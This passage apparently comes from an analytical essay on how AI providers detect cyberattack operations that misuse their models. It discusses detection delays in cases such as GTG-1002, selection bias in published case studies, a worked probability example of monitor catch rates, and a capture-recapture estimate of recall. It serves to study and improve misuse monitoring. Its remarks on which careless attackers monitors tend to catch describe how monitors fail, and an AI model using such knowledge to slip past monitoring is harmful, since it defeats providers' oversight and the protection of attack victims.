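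Even a detailed report of an operation can leave unclear how long the provider took to detect it, because the provider first has to notice something suspicious, then find the related accounts and victims, and may tell the public much later.

For GTG-1002, the second delay was ten days and the third was about two months. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's *Security* page dates the company's public account to 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. A rival provider that waited for either publication could have used it only to search old records, and with 30-day retention, many of those would already have been deleted.

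The second delay involves a difficult choice. Banning the first account a provider finds may alert the attackers, who could then abandon or change the others, but waiting until it has found them all lets the attack continue. With GTG-1002, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, which limited further harm but may have warned the operators.

Some attacks happen too quickly to allow this choice. ShinyHunters affiliates took over a victim's cloud systems in three hours, so a monitor that needed a day to detect the attack would have missed the whole escalation. One-day detection would still look excellent beside the periods in the table, but against an attack this fast it would mainly protect the next victim.

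### Why published cases can't give a detection rate

Providers publish case studies of attacks that they or somebody else caught. Calculating a detection rate also requires the number of attacks that nobody noticed. A provider that caught 100 operations could publish the same ten case studies whether it missed 50 others, for a detection rate of 67%, or 5,000, for a rate of 2%.

This is a selection effect, meaning that the way cases enter a sample makes the sample differ from the whole. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed have the same limitation. Anthropic selected further for its September 2026 report, choosing its "most notable and novel" cases, which it says aren't typical misuse.

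Long operations are especially likely to appear in such reports because they give a monitor more chances. If a monitor has a probability p of noticing an operation on any given day, and the days are independent, then over n days

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In an invented example, a monitor has a 2% chance of catching an operation on each day it runs, and there are 900 operations that last three days and 100 that last 30. The monitor would catch 5.9% of the short operations and 45.5% of the long ones.

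| Length | Operations | Caught | Share of all operations | Share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 900 | 53 | 90% | 54% |
| 30 days | 100 | 45 | 10% | 46% |

The monitor missed about 90% of attackers, but someone who read only about the caught operations would think it had a good record against attackers in general. They would also think that almost half of all attackers worked for a month.

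The same bias affects the signals described in providers' reports. If providers mostly catch attackers who work at high volume, reuse their files or leave conversations online, their reports will mostly describe such attackers, so we can't infer from them that most attackers are this careless.

Published times to detection leave out operations that nobody detected. An average of ten days, for example, would not include an attacker who worked for six months and stopped without anyone noticing.

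#### A better estimate

Cases that outsiders find can help estimate how many operations a provider misses, because the provider's own monitors didn't select them. Suppose victims and security companies discover 40 operations that used one provider's models, and the provider had already caught 10 of them. Its recall on this sample is 10/40, or 25%. At that rate, if it had caught 200 operations in total, there would have been roughly 200/0.25 = 800 operations.

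Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. The method assumes that the two catches are independent, which is doubtful for cyberattacks. A noisy attacker is easier for both a provider and a victim to notice, so the overlap between their detections would be too large and the estimate of recall too high. Even so, the result would be a rough upper limit on recall, and no one has published even that much for operations of this kind.

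For each operation, the provider would have to say when the activity began, when it first noticed and whether someone else had told it. The Mexican breach would be a good first entry if Anthropic and OpenAI gave those dates. Anthropic already does part of this elsewhere in its September report, where it promises to explain how it found each influence operation and who contributed, but its account of GTG-20006 has no such explanation.
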